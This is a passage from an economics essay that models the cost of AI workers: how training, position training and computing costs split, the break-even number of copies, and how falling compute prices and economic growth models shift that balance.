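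almost all of it for training. With 1,000 copies, each costs $10,000 + $2,000 + $5,000 = $17,000, and training accounts for 41%.

### The break-even point

Training and running cost the same when r = T/(nL) + s/L. Solving for n gives

**n = T/(rL − s)**

In the example, training and computing cost the same at $2,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 400 copies. Training takes the larger share with fewer copies, and computing does with more. The cost per copy keeps falling as copies are added, but it can't go below $15,000, because each copy needs its own computing and $5,000 of position training.

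There is a break-even point only if rL is larger than s. Otherwise, training takes the larger share however many copies there are.

| Change to the example | Break-even number of copies | Lowest possible cost per copy | Training's share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | $15,000 | 33% |
| r = $40,000 | 57 | $45,000 | 11% |
| r = $6,000 | 2,000 | $11,000 | 45% |
| r = $1,000 | None | $6,000 | 83% |
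| s = $500 | 211 | $10,500 | 5% |
| s = $20,000 | None | $30,000 | 67% |
| L = 3 years | 80 | $11,667 | 14% |
| L = 2 months | None | $40,000 | 75% |

Training takes its largest share of the cost in the row with r = $1,000, where copies are cheapest. A large training share therefore doesn't mean that copies are expensive, since it can result merely from cheap computing. In the last row, however, copies are expensive, and training takes the larger share because the firm has to repeat it six times a year.

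### Figures from actual estimates

Earlier sections supply rough estimates for each term. Erdil and Besiroglu put the computing for an AI worker at $15,000. Developers spend perhaps $10 billion on practice environments, which is about $12 million for each of the 830 occupations in American statistics. The average occupation has 187,000 jobs, so if copies filled them all, role training would cost $64 per copy. For position training, 100 hours of colleagues' time at $60 an hour comes to $6,000. If L is one year, the cost is

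$15,000 + $64 + $6,000 = $21,064,

of which training is 29%. Nearly all of that is position training. The break-even point is about 1,300 copies, fewer than the number of gambling managers in the United States.

All of these figures are uncertain. The $15,000 depends on a guess about the brain, developers don't spread their spending evenly over occupations, and the 100 hours come from human newcomers. The 100 hours affect training's share the most. If a copy needs only a page of instructions that takes an expert eight hours to write, s is $480 and training's share falls to 3.5%. If settling in costs ten weeks' wages, the low end of the Swiss estimate for skilled human hires, s is $24,000 and the share is 62%.

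### Spending more on training to save on running

So far T and r have been separate numbers, but developers can often trade one for the other. Suppose that multiplying the training budget by x divides the running cost by xᵃ. The total for all copies is then T + B/Tᵃ, where B is a constant that grows with the number of copies. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is smallest when

**T = a · (B/Tᵃ)**

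The cheapest plan therefore spends *a* times as much on training as on running. Epoch AI roughly estimated *a* at 1, so a developer minimising cost would spend about the same on each.

In the example with 1,000 copies, the developer spends $2 million on role training and $10 million a year on running. Raising the training budget to $4.47 million would cut the yearly running cost to $4.47 million, so each copy would cost $13,944 instead of $17,000. With 100,000 copies, the best training budget is $44.7 million. Each copy then costs $447 to run, plus $447 for its share of role training and the same $5,000 for position training, which is now 85% of the total. Making more copies thus lowers the running and role training costs per copy, at least within the limited range over which developers can trade one for the other, and only if the role training consists of computing.

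Training also makes a copy more accurate, but each improvement costs more than the last. In his 2022 blog post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that reducing errors by a factor of k usually multiplies the cost by more than k. If it multiplies the cost by k², going from 95% to 99% accuracy takes 25 times as much training. That may be worth the cost because a worker that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job without error only 36% of the time, compared with 82% at 99% accuracy. A 25-fold increase in T, from $2 million to $50 million, adds $48,000 per copy if there are 1,000 copies, but only $257 if there are 187,000.

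In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied 420 visual tasks from 263 occupations. They estimated that if each firm had to pay for its own system, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for such work. The share rises sharply if one system can serve every firm. Even then, a firm often does best to stop short of full accuracy and leave the hard cases to people. This keeps T down, but the firm still has to pay those people.

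### What happens as computing gets cheaper

The usual argument that training will take the larger share is that computing gets cheaper every year, while a supervisor's time doesn't. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

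If r fell at that rate and nothing else changed, the estimate of $21,064 would develop like this:

| | Running cost | Training cost | Total | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $15,000 | $6,064 | $21,064 | 29% |
| After one year | $1,154 | $6,064 | $7,218 | 84% |
| After two years | $89 | $6,064 | $6,153 | 99% |

Training would overtake computing as the larger cost in about four months. Its share would eventually reach 99%, because computing would get cheaper while the cost of training stayed the same. By then, the total cost of a copy would have fallen 71%, to $6,153. That is far cheaper than a human, who would cost $120,000 at $60 an hour for 2,000 hours. Further cuts in the price of computing could save an employer at most $89.

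The real fall in r may be slower. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader replied that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's sign-off, and that the total cost probably falls much more slowly. Another asked how much of the fall is due to AI companies selling at a loss.

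Better chips account for only part of the decline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that the amount of computing a dollar buys was growing by about 27% a year. At that rate, r would take almost four years to fall from $15,000 to the cost of training. Most of the 13-fold decline must come from better models and software, so an employer gets the full benefit only by switching models.

Switching to a new model can shorten L, because some lessons don't carry over. If switching means repeating all $6,000 of position training, it is worth doing in the first year, when it cuts the running cost by $13,846, but not in the second, when it would save only $1,065. The firm would then keep its old model, and r would stop falling long before computing became almost free.

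Training may also get cheaper if more capable models ask fewer questions and make fewer mistakes, but cheaper chips alone won't make that happen.

### The case that computing costs more

People who expected AI workers to be expensive once worried mainly about r. Barak pointed out in 2022 that a leading model already needed dozens of chips just to hold its weights, so making many copies would be hard. He estimated that a model with X trillion weights would cost $10X to $100X per hour of human-like work. This included the words the model "thinks" without saying and the several attempts it might need at each answer. He thought X would have to be at least 10 to 100. At X = 10, a 2,000-hour year would cost $200,000 to $2 million.

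His estimate for training was also large. It grows with the square of X, because a bigger model also needs more data, and reaches $50 billion for X = 10. At $100 an hour, running the model would cost more than training it only after 500 million hours of work, or 250,000 working years. A model twice as big costs twice as much to run but four times as much to train, so making models bigger pushes the break-even point further away. (This is the developer's original training, which the formula for c omits.)

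Barak also noted that keeping past work in a model's context could be expensive. In standard models, the computing needed grows with the square of the context's length, so a context 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as much computing. Some designs avoid most of this increase.

A year later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a far higher price. They thought earlier estimates of the brain's computing were about 100,000 times too low, by a factor of 1,000 because real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones and by another factor of 100 because neurons compute even when they don't fire. They estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, a human-equivalent AI would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They gave a 16% chance that the price would fall below $25 an hour by 2043.

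They were less worried about the cost of training, because one model could do billions of hours of work. People in even a medium-sized profession work hundreds of millions of hours a year, so they thought an AI pharmacist could earn back the cost of its training even if its developers had to start from scratch.

Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems do much skilled work for a few dollars, with far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. But long tasks can still be expensive.

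### What long tasks cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord divided the cost of running an AI agent on a task by the time the task would take a person. By his figures, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The older o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete with a 50% chance of success. Over a 2,000-hour year, these rates come to $26,000, $240,000 and $700,000. If training added $6,064, it would make up 19%, 2.5% and 0.9% of the total.

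A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's conclusion that costs are rising. It compares the cost of running an AI on a task with what a person would be paid to do it. For the longest tasks that each leading model could do with a 50% success rate, this ratio has not risen from one model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer ones. Progress hardly slowed even when the post counted only results that cost at most 1/32 of a human's pay. If a human earns $60 an hour, that limit is $1.88 an hour, or $3,750 for a working year, which would make training 62% of the total cost.

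The two analyses partly measure different things. Ord's highest figures come from pushing a model to the limit of its ability, where extra spending achieves little. A firm could instead give the agent shorter tasks or wait for the next model. Ord's examples are also more than a year old, and if the cost of the same work fell 13-fold in a year, $120 an hour would fall to about $9. Redwood's comparison is better evidence of the trend, but both analyses deal mainly with software tasks, which are easy to check.

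Longer tasks can cost far more to complete because an agent may fail at them more often. Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour the task would take a person, and its chance of success halves with every two hours of task length. It completes a two-hour task half the time, so each success costs $20 on average. It completes a 16-hour task once in 256 attempts, and each attempt costs $80. If nobody notices a failure until the end, a success costs $20,480 on average. A person would do the same job for $960.

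Now suppose the firm divides the job into eight two-hour parts and checks each one before starting the next. The agent needs two attempts per part on average, so the computing costs $160. If each check takes a person ten minutes, the 16 checks cost another $160. The total is $320, half of it for supervision, and the agent is again cheaper than the person. A firm can therefore reduce its computing bill by paying people to catch mistakes early, so one of these costs may be low only because the other is high.

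### Company bills and scarce chips

Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro said computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Engineers at Uber used up the company's whole 2026 AI budget by April, and the heaviest users elsewhere had bills of more than $150,000 a month.

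These examples don't show what one AI worker costs. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its computing may include experiments, and a programmer with a huge bill may be running many agents at once. Business Standard's *Tokens to usage* (2026) reports that moving from a chatbot to an agent can increase the tokens used for a task by a factor of 10 to 100. Only 5% to 15% of those tokens may go into the final answer, while the rest are used to process context. Higher token use is compatible with a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of reaching the same score, while companies keep giving AI more to do.

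According to the article, a firm must also prepare its data, connect the AI to existing software and manage security. The firm does much of this work only once, so it belongs in F, the firm-level cost that its copies share. The AI supplier's invoice doesn't include this work, so comparing the invoice with the payroll makes computing look like a larger share of the total cost than it is.

When chips are scarce, they can also cost much more to rent than to make and run. In May 2023, the lowest cloud price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could find for an H100 was $4.76 an hour, although they estimated that owning and powering one cost about $1 an hour.

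A shortage of chips could make r large even if an AI worker needs little computing. Suppose a human accountant costs $120,000 a year and training an AI replacement costs $6,064. A firm would then pay up to $113,936 a year for the computing, and competition between firms for chips could push the rent towards that figure. At that price, computing would make up 95% of the cost, but most of the money would be profit for the chips' owners. More chip production would eventually bring the price down, unless demand for AI workers grew just as fast.

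### How four economic models divide the cost

Economists who model an economy with AGI have to decide what a machine worker consists of, and that decision largely settles which cost dominates.

| Model | Training | Running | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2001) | Software bought for each job | Hardware that halves in price every two years | Free copying |
| *GATE* (2025) | Computing that widens the range of tasks AI can do | Computing that adds AI workers | Data and position training |
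| Restrepo (2025) | None once AGI exists | A fixed amount of computing for each kind of work | Learning and supervision |
| Banerjee and Singh (2026) | A one-time cost shared by all copies | A minimum that doesn't depend on ability | A separate cost for each position |

In the fullest version of Hanson's growth model, a machine's output on a job is

**(hardware)^σ × (software)^(1−σ)**

where σ is between 0 and 1. If σ is one half, doubling the hardware alone multiplies output by only 1.4. To double output, the owner has to double the software as well, as though the second copy of a program cost as much as the first. So Hanson's growth model treats software rather like position training, which every copy needs, whereas his wage statement divides the cost of training by the number of copies. The growth model also ignores the wearing out of capital, so software never goes out of date.

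With this equation, an owner who minimises costs always spends the fraction σ on hardware and the rest on software, however cheap hardware gets. If σ is one half and hardware becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost of the work falls by a factor of 3.6, and the two shares remain equal because the owner can replace some of the software with more hardware. The formula for c gives a different result because it doesn't allow this replacement. That is often realistic, since an AI accountant can't work out which Miller gets sixty days to pay just by using more chips.

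Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of how investment in AI affects the economy and how economic growth pays for more AI. Training and running AI use the same stock of computing. More training computing lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and more running computing provides more AI workers for those tasks. Better chips and algorithms make both cheaper, whereas the cost of human supervision stays fixed in the formula for c. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the availability and quality of data, which Reed considers the main obstacle to training AI for most jobs. The model includes the costs of quickly expanding the stock of chips and other capital, but not those of settling an AI worker into a position.

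Restrepo describes two ways the transition to AGI could go. If computing is plentiful, AI takes over each kind of work as soon as somebody discovers how to automate it. If computing is scarce, people learn how to automate work before they have enough chips to do it. People who think training is the main cost expect something like the first case, while those who think the main cost is running the AI expect the second. In the long run, AI in Restrepo's model does all the work that growth depends on, but it may leave some other work to people because the computing is worth more elsewhere.

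Banerjee and Singh assume that a more capable model needn't cost more to run. Ord's figures for long tasks suggest that this assumption can be wrong when a job is near the limit of what the model can do. Banerjee and Singh also include human oversight among the costs that rise with each layer of management, and calculate those costs as a percentage of what an AI worker at the bottom costs. With two layers and a 20% increase at each, an AI manager at the top costs 1.44 times as much as a worker. If the worker's cost falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the extra cost of the manager falls from $4,400 to $440. In their model, oversight therefore gets cheaper whenever computing does, even though a person who checks the work still charges the same hourly rate. Their separate cost for risk doesn't shrink in this way.

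Restrepo concludes that wages end up tied to the cost of computing, which might make supervision cheaper. If the supervisor and the learner do the same kind of work, 100 hours of supervision would then cost no more than 100 hours of running an AI. That is 5% of the cost of running it for a 2,000-hour year, so training would take a small share of the total even if computing became extremely cheap. But this holds only if an AI already knows what the supervisor knows. If only the bakery's owner knows which customers pay late, a new AI accountant still has to learn this from the owner, whose time costs as much as before.
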